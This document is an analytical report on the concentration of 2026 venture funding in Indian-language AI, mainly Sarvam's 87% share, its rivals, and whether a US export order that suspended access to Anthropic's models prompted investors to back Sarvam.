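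The 87% figure is useful for judging who has new money to spend in 2027, but 59% better reflects how investors have divided their money among Indian-language companies since the field was young. Even 59% gives an index of at least 0.35, which is as concentrated as if fewer than three companies had split the funding equally.

### How much depends on HCLTech

HCLTech's $150 million purchase was about 38% of the field's funding in 2026. It was nearly three times what all the companies other than Sarvam raised that year, and more than half of what the field raised from October 2021 to the end of 2025.

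If HCLTech had not invested and every other investor had paid the amount it actually paid, Sarvam's share would have been 79%. But HCLTech led the June sale, and the others might not have invested without it. If the June sale had failed and the August one had gone ahead, the share would have been 63%.

Das reads the year's funding as a sign that investors are favouring a few companies they expect to do very well. The evidence for this is weak, because the 87% comes from two share sales at the same price, and one buyer supplied almost half the money. HCLTech was also a strategic investor, so its purchase is a poor guide to how an ordinary venture fund would choose between Sarvam and, for example, Gnani.

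Sarvam's high share doesn't mean that it took money from other language companies. Stanford argues that the four largest American deals of 2025 probably did not divert funds from other startups, since much of the money came from big technology companies. HCLTech's $150 million probably didn't either, since HCLTech would be very unlikely to have split it among smaller language companies if the Sarvam deal had failed.

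### All Indian AI companies

Funding for Indian AI as a whole also became more concentrated in 2026. People Matters and IANS report these figures from Tracxn:

| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity funding | $822 million | $1.6 billion |
| Rounds | 149 | 87 |
| Average round | $5.5 million | $18.5 million |
| Companies funded for the first time | 60 | 24 |
| Investors | 169 | 111 |

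The ten largest rounds brought in 90% of Indian AI funding in 2026. Neysa received 37% of the record total, and Sarvam about 22%. The rest of the sector raised roughly $660 million, a fifth less than the whole sector had raised a year earlier.

The index for all Indian AI is about 0.2. Neysa contributes 0.14, Sarvam 0.05 and the data-centre company Yotta, which raised $150 million, 0.01. The others probably add little, because dozens of companies shared the remaining funding. An index of 0.2 is equivalent to five equal-sized companies, while the index for Indian-language AI is equivalent to 1.3.

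Even the city figures mostly reflect Neysa and Sarvam. IANS reports that Mumbai's share of the funding rose from 2% to 48% in a year, but Neysa raised $600 million of the city's $765 million. Sarvam raised almost half of Bengaluru's $711 million.

The fall in the number of companies receiving first-time funding, from 60 to 24, may be somewhat overstated, since small deals are often added to databases months later. But it is probably real, because seed funding also fell by 42% to $69.2 million, and the number of international investors fell by 38% to 29.

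### Is Indian funding more widely spread than the world's?

Tracxn's February 2026 report on sovereign AI suggested that Indian AI funding was "more widely spread across firms" than global funding, as the New Indian Express (2026) summarised it. Worldwide, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised an estimated $170 billion, or 36% of the $473 billion total.

This comparison used money raised over many years. In 2026, Indian AI companies had raised $626 million by the time the report came out, and Neysa had raised $600 million of that, or 96%.

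Tracxn's claim still holds up fairly well over the longer period. Adding the money raised since February brings the Indian total to between $6.5 billion and $7.1 billion, depending on whether the earlier total included Neysa's round. Neysa and Sarvam have about 15% of that. But if Tracxn counts Uniphore, which has raised nearly $985 million, as an Indian AI company, the three have 28% to 30%, not far below the 36% for the three American companies.

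The claim is wrong for 2026 alone. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports worldwide figures from CB Insights, an American data company. AI companies raised $495.5 billion from January to September, of which OpenAI raised $132 billion (27%) and Anthropic $95 billion (19%). Together they had 46%, compared with 59% for the top two in India. The concentration index for the world is about 0.11, the same as for a market of nine equal-sized companies.

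Tracxn's world total for the same months is much lower, at $383.5 billion. CB Insights' amounts for OpenAI and Anthropic can't reliably be divided by that total, because CB Insights clearly counts deals that Tracxn leaves out, and the two companies' amounts may include some of them. Doing so would give 59%, the same as in India.

India's share is higher partly because its market is small. CB Insights counted about 8,200 AI deals worldwide in those nine months, while Tracxn counted 87 in India, where a single large deal therefore has a big effect on the percentages. It is fairer to compare the same proportion of deals than the same number of companies. The ten largest Indian rounds were 11% of all rounds and brought in 90% of the money. Worldwide, 299 deals of at least $100 million made up 4% of venture deals across all industries in the third quarter and brought in 80% of the money, according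 to Kommersant. By this measure, world funding may be just as uneven as India's.

Other databases show a similar pattern. The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026), citing the database Crunchbase, reports that 27 of the roughly 6,000 startups funded in the third quarter received about a third of the world's venture money.

Funding can be even more concentrated in a single quarter. According to PitchBook (2026), US venture funding reached $267.2 billion in the first three months of 2026, but would have been 73.2% lower without the five largest deals. OpenAI's $122 billion round was 46% of the total. This is arguably more remarkable than Sarvam's 87%, because the US total covers every industry in the world's largest venture market, while Sarvam's field had only nine rounds.

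### France and Mistral

France, like India, has one leading developer of large language models, Mistral. In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion), roughly ten times what Sarvam raised in the whole year. Journal du Net's *Portée par Mistral AI, la French tech signe un mois de septembre* (2026) puts the total for all French AI startups that month at €3.08 billion, so Mistral's share was 97%.

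The next two months show that one month is far too short a period to measure concentration. In October, AI startups raised only €24.8 million, according to Journal du Net's *Les start-up françaises ont levé 700 millions d'euros en octobre* (2026). In November, the robotics company Genesis AI raised €455 million, or 90% of the €505.4 million listed in Journal du Net's *Les start-up françaises ont levé 680 millions d'euros en novembre* (2026). Mistral's share over the three months was 83%.

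Any figure for French AI funding for the year so far is an estimate. ChannelNews' *Startups : les levées de fonds bondissent de 65% au premier semestre* (2026) reports that French software companies, including AI companies, raised nearly €1.8 billion in the first half of 2026. About half of this, €890 million, went to one AI company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. French AI startups therefore raised between €890 million and €1.8 billion in those six months, and another €3.6 billion from September to November.

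With the lower figure for the first half, Mistral's share from January to November is at most 67%, since the calculation leaves out July and August. With the higher figure, the share is 55%, and it would fall below half only if AI startups had raised more than about €590 million in those two months. The two sources may define AI slightly differently, but Mistral probably has between half and two-thirds of French AI funding for the year.

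This share can be compared with Sarvam's 22% of all Indian AI funding, since both categories include every kind of AI company. Sarvam's 87% is its share of a much narrower category, Indian-language AI. Mistral's share of funding for French-language AI would probably be higher than 87%. France's AI funding in 2026 therefore depends more on one model developer than India's does.

| Market | Period in 2026 | Largest recipient | Its share | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
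|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian-language AI | January–October | Sarvam | 87% | 1.3 |
| French AI | January–November | Mistral | at most 67% | at least 2 |
| Indian AI | January–September | Neysa | 37% | about 5 |
| World AI | January–September | OpenAI | 27% | about 9 |

Mistral's lead has also lasted longer. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, almost three-quarters of all French startup funding that month, while Sarvam raised almost nothing that year. However, France has more large startups outside AI. Journal du Net's *Méga-tours, croissance fulgurante, boom entrepreneurial… 5 enseignements sur la tech européenne* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment firm Atomico that French startups will raise $12.3 billion in 2026. Mistral's 2026 round is about 28% of that total.

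### Funding is not sales

Competition authorities usually calculate the Herfindahl index from sales to judge whether a few companies control a market. An index of 0.75 based on sales would mean that customers had little choice, while the same index based on funding means only that investors put most of their money into one company in that period.

Shares of funding and revenue can differ widely. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reports a much larger share of revenue for the two companies than the 46% of funding they had in 2026. The two figures probably cover different sets of companies, but a gap in this direction makes sense because many startups raise money long before they sell much.

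The company that raises the most doesn't necessarily sell the most. OpenAI raised 39% more than Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026, but Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* reports that investors and customers consider their revenue about equal. That comparison depends on accounting methods. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI had been leaving out the partners' cut. The choice of method explained a $20 billion gap between two published figures for OpenAI's annual revenue.

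Sales of Indian-language AI are almost certainly less concentrated than funding. Sarvam's revenue of ₹45.1 crore would be 87% of the field's sales only if the other 33 companies together sold about ₹7 crore (roughly $700,000). Gnani alone, which has more than 200 business customers, very probably sells more than that.

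## The companies that shared the other $54 million

Gnani had revenue of ₹53.87 crore (about $6 million) in fiscal year 2025, according to Business Today. Sarvam had less revenue than that the following year, yet it raised more than 20 times as much as Gnani in 2026. Unless Gnani's sales have since fallen, Sarvam has less than half of the field's revenue, even though it received 87% of the funding.

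Tracxn counted seven rounds by companies other than Sarvam in 2026, totaling $54 million. Das gives the amount for only one, Gnani's $4.2 million round in July. Company announcements and filings help fill in the rest.

### The rounds of 2026

These are the known rounds by companies that are in Tracxn's category or could reasonably be:

| Company | Month | Amount | Lead investor | In Tracxn's category? |
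|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnani | March | $7.2 million to $10 million | Aavishkaar Capital | Yes |
| NuPlay | March | $14.7 million to $16.4 million | Unknown | Yes |
| Gnani | July | $4.2 million | Unknown | Yes |
| Smallest.ai | July | $21 million | Unknown | Unclear |
| Ringg AI | August | up to $15 million | Peak XV Partners | Unclear |
| Navana.ai | September | $4.2 million | Ronnie Screwvala | Unclear |
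| Karta AI | October | $3 million | Peer Capital and Cedar Hill Capital | Unclear |

Gnani announced $10 million in March, but *Gnani.ai Raises INR 68 Cr Funding Led by Aavishkaar Capital* (Entrepreneur India, 2026) cites regulatory filings for ₹68 crore, or $7.2 million. Some of the announced money may have arrived later, since *Gnani.ai hires senior executives across BFSI, product and AI delivery* (Padmanabhan, 2026) referred in May to a first tranche of the $10 million round. If the July money completed that round, Gnani raised $11.4 million over the year, not $14.2 million.

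NuPlay's amount is also uncertain. Briter's *Nurix AI*, a database entry under the company's old name, lists a $16.4 million equity round dated 4 March. The other published figure, $14.7 million, is probably for the same deal.

VCCircle's *Ringg AI, Runable, Scooby’s Club pocket early-stage cheques* (2026) reports that Ringg's $15 million is the total for its Series A after an extension in August. Part of that money may therefore date from before 2026. Navana raised ₹40 crore, according to VCCircle's *HerSpace, Lickicious, Navana.ai, Reagvis Labs secure fresh funding* (2026).

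The seven rounds in the table can't be the seven that Tracxn counted, because even without Ringg, the lowest amounts for the other six add up to slightly more than $54 million. Tracxn most likely left out Smallest.ai, which calls itself a San Francisco-based research lab in *Smallest.ai gets $21 Million in Funding to Build Voice 4.0* (2026). If all of Ringg's money counts, the remaining six rounds total $48 million to $53 million, which leaves $1 million to $6 million for a seventh round not in the table. Other combinations would also fit Tracxn's total.

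With Gnani's July round included, at most $28 million is left for companies other than Gnani and NuPlay, so Equal AI's $30 million almost certainly isn't in the total.

Skit.ai, Soket and Gan AI do not appear to have announced rounds in 2026, though any of them could still have raised the missing few million. No new round seems to have followed Tracxn's report. Karta's legal adviser issued a statement about its funding in mid-November, but CiOL's *Karta AI Targets Complex Banking Calls With ₹28.52 Cr Funding* (2026) shows that the statement referred to the October deal.

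If Tracxn missed Smallest.ai, Ringg, Navana, Karta and Equal altogether, adding them would raise the field's total by $73 million and lower Sarvam's share to 73%.

GreyLabs raised its money earlier, in October 2025. Pathak, in *GreyLabs AI raises Rs 85 Cr led by Elevation*, puts the round at ₹85 crore ($9.6 million). That is more than 40% of the $23 million that companies other than Sarvam raised that year, according to Tracxn. The other eight rounds in that total averaged about $1.7 million.

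### Gnani and Bolna

Gnani, founded in 2016 by Ganesh Gopalan and Ananth Nagaraj, sells voice agents built on its own speech models. Business Today reports that its revenue more than doubled in fiscal year 2025 and that it made a net profit of ₹3.19 crore after a small loss the year before.

The company has needed little outside money so far because customers' payments cover much of what investors would otherwise have to fund. In the spring, Bera put its total funding at roughly $15 million. Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission startup Gnani raises $10 mn from Aavishkaar, Info Edge* reports that the founders still own about 45% of the company, a large stake after ten years and several share sales.

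Gnani's models are also much smaller than Sarvam's. In February 2026, Gnani presented a voice-to-voice model with 5 billion parameters, which answers speech with speech without converting it to text in between. Gopalan plans to expand it to 14 billion parameters and later to 70 billion, which may require much more capital.

Bolna, another Indian voice company, rents its models. It sells software that picks a model for each call based on the language, accent, task and required response speed, and switches when a better model appears. *3 Indian AI Startups in the Spotlight*, from the newsletter activatesignal, reports that a call handled by a person costs an Indian company ₹13 to ₹14 including overheads, while one handled by Bolna costs as little as ₹2.

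Most of Bolna's customers are small businesses that pay small amounts. They can connect a phone number and a customer database and have an agent running within minutes. Large companies want Bolna's engineers to build the agents into their own systems, which takes more staff and time. At the time of the article, Bolna had signed two such clients and was running trials with four more.

Renting models spares Bolna the cost of training them, but the company still has to learn how Indian calls go wrong. For example, noise filters built mainly for English can mistake speech in another language for background noise and suppress it.

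The heads of the two companies disagree about which approach will last. Gopalan argues that a company with its own models controls its prices, response times and quality. Maitreya Wagh, Bolna's chief executive, doubts that any single model can meet the needs of businesses across India. Of the 244 Indian developers activatesignal surveyed, 74% built on closed models owned by other companies, which puts most of them closer to Wagh in practice.

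However, some companies that began with applications are moving towards Gopalan's position. Ringg has its own speech recogniser, Parrot, and plans to develop small language models. NuPlay introduced its Axon models in November. This work doesn't require funding on Sarvam's scale. Ringg's whole Series A, which will also pay for expansion abroad, was $15 million.

### GreyLabs, NuPlay and the market for bank calls

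GreyLabs' founders followed banks' field agents for days before deciding that their first product would be software that analyses calls, one of them says in *GreyLabs AI*, an interview with Elevation Capital, which has invested in the company. GreyLabs added voice agents in 2025, the year it raised the $9.6 million. Including a seed round of just over $1.5 million, it has raised about $11 million, slightly less than Gnani.

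NuPlay has raised much more than either. Briter lists $43.9 million in three deals since 2024, which is slightly more than the $41 million Sarvam had publicly announced before 2026. NuPlay raised $27.5 million of its total in 2024, in a round led by the venture firms General Catalyst and Accel, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It raised most of its money before it introduced any models of its own, so training costs alone don't explain why some of these companies raise more than others. Its plans for the American market and the earlier success of its founder, Mukesh Bansal, may have mattered more.

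Many of these companies sell mainly to banks and insurers. Navana sells them speech models for 12 Indian languages and 45 dialects. Karta has more than ten financial institutions as clients. It works on requests that take several steps, such as correcting a wrong loan deduction, where an agent has to look up records in more than one system and apply the bank's rules. Ringg's customers include the insurance marketplace Policybazaar and the broker Groww.

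A new company can enter this market with a few million dollars, as Karta has done. Competition probably also keeps individual rounds small, since investors can choose among several similar companies and none is clearly ahead.

### Soket and Gan AI

Soket plans an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, larger than any Sarvam had presented by February 2026. It is meant for India's many languages and for use in defence, healthcare and education. If Soket releases it openly, customers will be able to run it without paying Soket, so the company will probably have to earn money by adapting and maintaining it for them.

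There is no public sign that the model is finished. activatesignal's *India AI Year in Review 2025* listed it among the models that eight organisations were building with government support. Business Standard wrote in March 2026 that Soket "will develop" the model, and Das used the same words in October. The 2025 list also described Sarvam as building a model with 120 billion parameters, and Sarvam presented one with 105 billion in February. Soket may have made unpublished progress, but it is at least eight months behind Sarvam.

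Gan AI's 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model for many languages was also still a plan in October.

Soket can't have raised much private money in 2026. If Tracxn counts Soket, the company raised at most the $28 million that did not go to Sarvam, Gnani or NuPlay, which is less than a tenth of what Sarvam raised. Government-subsidised chips can cover part of the cost of training, but Soket also has to pay researchers and collect data.

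### Did Sarvam crowd out the others?

One worry about Sarvam's 87% share is that the company took money its rivals would otherwise have received. This could have happened if investors had a fixed sum for Indian-language AI and Sarvam's backers would have funded its rivals instead.

Sarvam's rivals raised $54 million in 2026, up from $23 million in 2025, and their average round grew from about $2.6 million to $7.7 million. They might have raised even more without Sarvam, so the increase alone doesn't show whether Sarvam took money from them. But outside Sarvam and Neysa, Indian AI companies raised about a fifth less in the first nine months of 2026 than the whole sector had a year earlier. If Sarvam had taken money from its rivals, they should have done worse than startups elsewhere in Indian AI, but they did much better.

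The number of rounds did fall, from nine to seven. Gnani had two of the seven, so at most six companies other than Sarvam raised money, and at least 27 raised none. This drop is the best evidence for crowding out, but it is weak, because rounds fell more in Indian AI as a whole (42%) than in this group (22%). Many of the 27 may also not have been trying to raise money, since startups don't do so every year.

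The timing makes the evidence on both sides less certain. Gnani and NuPlay raised between $22 million and $26 million in March, about as much as all the companies except Sarvam raised in 2025. Sarvam first sold shares this year in June, so that sale could only have affected its rivals' later rounds, and there were few of those. But investors knew in March that a large deal was likely, because Business Standard reported Sarvam's talks in its article on Gnani's funding.

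Investors did not have a fixed sum to invest either. Equity funding for Indian AI nearly doubled to a record in the first nine months of the year, IANS reported, and venture firms can move money between countries. Several Indian venture firms, including Peak XV and Elevation, have hired partners in the United States and are investing more in American AI startups, according to activatesignal's review of 2025.

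In May 2026, two of Sarvam's backers, Peak XV and Bessemer, invested in Vapi, a voice company in San Francisco. Peak XV led the $50 million round, according to Creative Collaboration's *Vapi raises $50m Series B led by Peak XV* (2026). activatesignal lists Vapi as a possible competitor to Bolna. Without the Sarvam deal, the two firms could therefore have put that money into American companies rather than Gnani or Navana.

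Peak XV also led Ringg's extension in August, two months after buying more Sarvam shares. Ringg sells voice agents and Sarvam mainly sells models, so Peak XV could back both without funding two direct competitors. A venture firm with shares in Sarvam would probably be more reluctant to invest in Soket.

Most of Sarvam's other money would probably not have gone to a rival. HCLTech and Nvidia, the two strategic investors, supplied more than half of the $308 million. Bessemer's $50 million was more than three times what Gnani had ever raised, and few of the smaller companies could have used an investment of that size. Accel is a better example of an investor that might have chosen between Sarvam and the others. It backed NuPlay in 2024 and was in talks with Sarvam in March 2026, but is not among Sarvam's known investors.

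Gopalan told Bera that Gnani had raised money because of strong growth and demand, and Business Today quotes him as saying that the company "is adequately funded". He had an incentive to sound confident, because the round was still open and he was hoping for more investors. He also said this before Sarvam's sale in June.

Shilpa Maheshwari of Aavishkaar Capital, which led Gnani's March round, told Business Today that Gnani's ability to work in many languages had been "a turning point" in the decision to invest. Her firm, at least, still found a smaller language company attractive despite the prospect of a much larger deal at Sarvam.

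Mint quotes an industry expert as saying that "clear winners in their own ecosystems" would gain access to large investments from India's big business groups. Mint's sources also regarded Sarvam as largely uncontested in India. If business groups share that view, a second model developer will find it hard to raise a similar amount, even if Sarvam draws no investment away from companies that sell voice agents.

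Soket and Gan AI are therefore the companies Sarvam most plausibly crowded out, since both plan large models and have no known private funding from 2026. Even for them, Sarvam's share sales are a doubtful explanation, because in 2025, when Sarvam raised almost nothing, all the other companies together raised only $23 million, nearly half of which went to GreyLabs. Investors were already unwilling to fund a second large Indian model before Sarvam raised its $308 million.

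## Whether the US export order of June 2026 brought the money

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two strongest models. Tracxn's report connects this order to the jump in Sarvam's funding in 2026. In a passage that Das quotes, Tracxn writes that Sarvam "raised twice in the eight weeks that followed", which only establishes the sequence of events. But Tracxn also argues there that the shutdown turned an abstract worry about dependence on foreign AI into a concrete one, which implies that the order helped to bring in the money.

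### The order of 12 June

Anthropic sold one of the models, Fable 5, to the general public. The other, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only a limited group could use it, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone and kept its other models available.

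Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company objected that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order had a new legal basis. Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the US Commerce Department had told companies for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. In this order, the department treated remote use as an export and required a licence for it. If that reading stands, the US could cut India off from any American model that people use over the internet. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has asked a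 court to strike down the order, arguing in part that the department exceeded its powers.

The cut-off lasted 19 days. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the controls on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The restored service had stricter safety filters, and Financial Express' *Is Claude Fable 5 still inaccessible in India despite US clearance?* (2026) warned that some routine coding requests would go to an older model for a while.

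### The reaction in India

Indian officials first tried to regain access to Anthropic's models. A senior official said India would also raise the matter through diplomatic channels, and predicted that the lasting damage would be to Anthropic's revenue (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). The government also asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend steps towards self-reliance (Rakshit Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). The government had already been planning a larger budget for the next phase of its AI programme.

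The effect on companies depended on what they used the models for. The head of the security firm 63SATS Cybertech told Das and Aryan that Indian banks had been designing automated security tests around the two models, and that without them, fixing a software flaw would take weeks instead of hours. Pankit Desai, who runs another security firm, Sequretek, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but losing Mythos 5 was a setback. The order was awkward for Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, which had announced a partnership with Anthropic covering 50,000 of its employees one day earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

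Investors and founders drew different conclusions. Mohandas Pai, a prominent technology investor, called for a state fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. Aakrit Vaish of Activate said that the suspension "completely changes things". Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, which had backed Sarvam in 2023, answered that talent and computing power matter more than capital.

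On 14 June, the day before Sarvam announced its funding, co-founder Pratyush Kumar posted that the ban was "a good instigation" for recognising the need for sovereignty (Business Today, 2026). In another post, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*, he argued that anyone whose main technology has "external control loops" has to accept being vulnerable.

### Tracxn's argument, step by step

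Tracxn doesn't spell out its reasoning. For the order to explain Sarvam's funding, three things have to be true:

1. The order made dependence on foreign models look riskier.
2. Investors responded by putting money into Sarvam.
3. Without the order, Sarvam would have raised less money, raised it later or sold its shares at a lower price.

The Indian reaction is good evidence that dependence on the US looked riskier after the order. Access returned on 1 July, but that probably didn't remove the worry, since the US government had shown that it could act without warning.

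It is less obvious that a worried investor would choose Sarvam. Users who lost the two models could switch to another American model, as Greenberg Traurig discussed, or to an open-source one, as Vembu recommended. Sarvam's models couldn't replace the lost ones, because they were not close to Fable 5 in ability, according to The Next Web. Sarvam did plan to spend some of the new money on a model for cybersecurity, the work for which Desai missed Mythos 5. But it announced this plan only three days after the order, and those days included a weekend, so the plan probably predated the order.

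The claim that Sarvam would have done worse without the export order is the hardest to support, because the press had already been reporting on the deal for almost three months when the order came.

### The negotiations since March

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | $200 million to $250 million | about $1.5 billion | Advanced talks with Nvidia, Accel and HCLTech |
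| 1 April | $250 million | $1.5 billion | Accel out, Bessemer interested |
| 6 April | $300 million to $350 million | $1.5 billion to $1.55 billion | Close possible the following week |
| 20 April | $320 million to $350 million | about $1.5 billion | Term sheets signed |
| 14 May | $300 million | $1.5 billion | HCLTech to lead with $150 million |
| **12 June** | | | **US order** |
| 15 June | $234 million | $1.5 billion | First close announced |
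| **30 June** | | | **US order lifted** |
| August | $74 million | $1.51 billion | Nvidia, Glade Brook and others invest |

The first report of the talks, in Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI To Raise $250Mn from Nvidia, Accel & HCLTech* (2026), already gave the valuation at which Sarvam sold shares in June. By 6 April the planned amount had grown by about $100 million, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Nears Mega Fundraise to Take on Global AI Giants*. Two weeks later the investors had signed term sheets, Outlook Business reported. A term sheet usually doesn't oblige anyone to pay, but it means the two sides have agreed on the price and main conditions of the deal.

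These reports relied on unnamed sources, who may have wanted to attract more investors, but the details turned out to be accurate. In mid-May, *HCLTech Plans To Invest $150 Million In Sarvam AI* (Rakshit Kumar, 2026) and Outlook Business both repeated a report by the news site Moneycontrol that HCLTech would invest $150 million and Bessemer $50 million. HCLTech invested $150 million in June, and Bessemer invested about $50 million.

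The order also came very late in the process. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, or 2:51 a.m. on Saturday in India. HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026) dates the investment to 5:30 p.m. on Monday, 15 June, about 63 hours later. Two companies could hardly negotiate a $150 million share purchase from scratch in that time, most of it a weekend, though they could make a final decision on one that was ready to sign.

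The August money fits the same pattern. Reports in April and May had named Nvidia and Glade Brook as likely investors. Glade Brook was discussing $20 million to $25 million in April and paid about $20 million. The New Indian Express described the August money as part of the round that Sarvam had been discussing since earlier in the year. Both payments behind "raised twice" therefore came from talks that began in March at the latest.

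### How much money the order could explain

Among the known investors, only Gaja Capital, IndiGo Ventures and a group of individuals and family offices seem to have been missing from the reports before the order. They put in about $28 million together. Suppose that none of them would have invested without it. Sarvam would have raised $280 million, and its share of the field's funding would have been:

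**280 / (280 + 54) = 84%**

That is one percentage point below its share with the full $308 million. Some of these investors may also have been in the talks all along, since the May reports mentioned unnamed "others".

The order would have to account for far more money to explain why one company dominates the field. The other companies raised $54 million, so Sarvam's share would fall below half only if it had raised less than that. The order would therefore have to be responsible for more than $254 million of Sarvam's $308 million. That is hardly possible, because investors had signed term sheets for a deal of about that size in April, before the order.

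The total did not grow after the order either, and Sarvam raised less than the press had expected in April. Amazon and the venture firm Prosperity7, both named in the spring reports, are not among the known investors. Neither is Activate, presumably Vaish's firm, which the May report had named. The order may have persuaded some investors to join, but it apparently didn't bring these three back.

The price is weaker evidence. Sarvam sold its August shares at the June price, although the order might have made the company look more valuable in the meantime. But investors who join a round late usually pay the same price as the first ones, so the price would be expected to stay the same whether or not demand had risen. The June price is also hard to interpret because the two sides had agreed on it in the spring. It rules out only a large last-minute increase.

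A general fear of foreign models should also have helped other Indian developers. But Gnani's $4.2 million in July may only have completed its March round, and Soket and Gan AI have announced no new funding. Investors may have reacted to the order by backing only the strongest Indian company, but in that case something else made Sarvam the strongest.

### What the order may have changed

The best argument for Tracxn's view is that the deal's closing date kept slipping. On 1 April a source expected the final close in "a few weeks", according to Inshorts' *Bessemer may join Sarvam AI's $250-mn funding round as Accel opts out*. Five days later, the deal could reportedly close within a week, but in mid-May the close was still weeks away. The investors may have been hesitating, and the order may have given them a reason to commit.

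HCLTech's filing is consistent with this. The company expected to complete the purchase within two weeks of signing, and completed it on 25 June. If it kept to that schedule, it signed no earlier than 11 June, and the announcement on 15 June suggests that it signed that day. HCLTech could probably still have withdrawn when news of the order came, as Accel had already done by leaving the talks.

Sarvam announced the first close about a month after the May report, which had predicted a close in the "coming weeks". Such delays are common, because lawyers have to examine the company and write the contracts after the term sheets are signed. The first close left part of the round unfilled. Mint noted that Sarvam gave no date for the rest, so three days after the order some of the expected investors were still not ready to pay.

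Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other founder, told Business Standard after the announcement that the US measures were a "wake-up call" and that countries could not take access to such technology for granted, Rediff reported. He was describing a lesson for India and did not say that the order had persuaded anyone to buy shares. He also had an obvious interest in presenting his company as the answer. Sarvam did not mention the order in its announcement, nor did HCLTech in its filing. These omissions don't prove much, since both texts were probably almost finished by 12 June, and a company with American customers has little reason to criticise Washington in a filing.

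The order could also have helped Sarvam win customers, which would affect its later funding more than this round. In its announcement, Sarvam reported that daily interactions on its conversational platform had doubled in two months and that developers' use of its models had tripled in three. Almost all of that growth came before the order. Raghavan told Business Today (2026) that the company had already arranged long-term access to chips because it expected demand to grow.

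The August investors may have seen the order as a sign of future demand for Indian models. Access to Fable 5 had returned by then, but Indian banks and ministries had recently seen that it could be cut off. Nvidia, though American, could benefit from that demand because a country that trains more of its own models needs more chips.

### The older case for sovereign AI

Sovereign AI means AI whose models, data and computers a country controls, so that no foreign government or company can withdraw them. According to Shrivastava, the idea had been gaining support for about two years before the order. It could therefore have influenced investors in March and April, whereas the order was not issued until June.

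Sarvam was already marketing itself as a sovereign AI company before the June order. In February, a PIB document described its products as a "full-stack sovereign AI ecosystem". The same month, Raghavan complained to Business Today (2026) that foreign companies were giving away services that cost billions to build, which he called dumping. He wanted the Indian government to become an early customer for local alternatives. A March article in Business Today (2026) discussed what it would take for India's sovereign AI push to last.

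Raghavan's argument in February was mainly about price. He feared that free foreign products would keep Indian ones from finding customers. The June order supported a different argument, that a foreign government might cut off access to those products. Tracxn is right that this danger had become more concrete, but investors already had other reasons to want an Indian model developer.

The investors' explanations fit the older idea at least as well as the order. In *Building sovereign AI for India*, Gupta, Mitra and Tandon of Bessemer Venture Partners ask "whose AI will power national infrastructure?" and mention changing geopolitics and India's policy of self-reliance. They may have had the order in mind, but Bessemer had been in talks with Sarvam since about early April. Bessemer also presents Sarvam as one of several investments in a new set of Indian digital systems, which it compares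 with the national identity and payment systems. This suggests a broader plan for India that didn't depend on one event.

HCLTech's motives were partly commercial. According to the filing, it expected to develop models for its own clients and sell sovereign AI to governments and regulated industries. FLAME University reports that HCLTech also has a partnership with OpenAI, so it wasn't avoiding American models. It only had to believe that some of its clients would pay for an alternative.

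The wish for sovereign AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the funding than the export order. It is also harder to test, because it has no single date and almost everyone involved in the deal uses the phrase "sovereign AI". The February launch of Sarvam's two large models is a competing explanation for the timing. In both March and April, Outlook Business linked investors' growing interest to that launch. Government support, which helped Sarvam train the models, is another competing explanation.

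### Evidence that would settle the question

HCLTech's records would be the most useful evidence. If the company gave final approval for the purchase before 12 June, the order cannot have caused almost half of Sarvam's funding. If it approved the purchase on 14 or 15 June after weeks of doubt, Tracxn's explanation would look much more plausible. Emails or minutes from those days could show whether anyone mentioned Anthropic.

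The April term sheets would show how much each investor had agreed to pay. If an investor raised its amount after 12 June, that would be evidence that the order had an effect, especially if the investor gave the order as a reason. For Gaja Capital and IndiGo Ventures, the important question is whether they first spoke to Sarvam before or after that date.

Customer contracts could show a slower effect. If banks and ministries signed with Sarvam after June because they feared another cut-off, its revenue should rise faster than expected from the earlier growth in usage. Sarvam's next funding round would also be a better test of the order's effect on the price than the August sale, because investors will negotiate the whole round after the order.

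## State support and the cost of training a large model

On 26 April 2025, Sarvam became the first company to receive subsidised chips from the Indian government for building an AI model. This was more than a year before the US export order, so state backing could have influenced investors from the start of their talks with Sarvam. Cost may also explain the 87% share, because a company that tries to train a very large model has to raise far more than one that sells voice agents.

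### How the government chose developers

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year programme run by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion). On 30 January 2025 it invited startups, researchers and institutions to propose foundation models trained on Indian data. It received 506 proposals, according to its website, IndiaAI.

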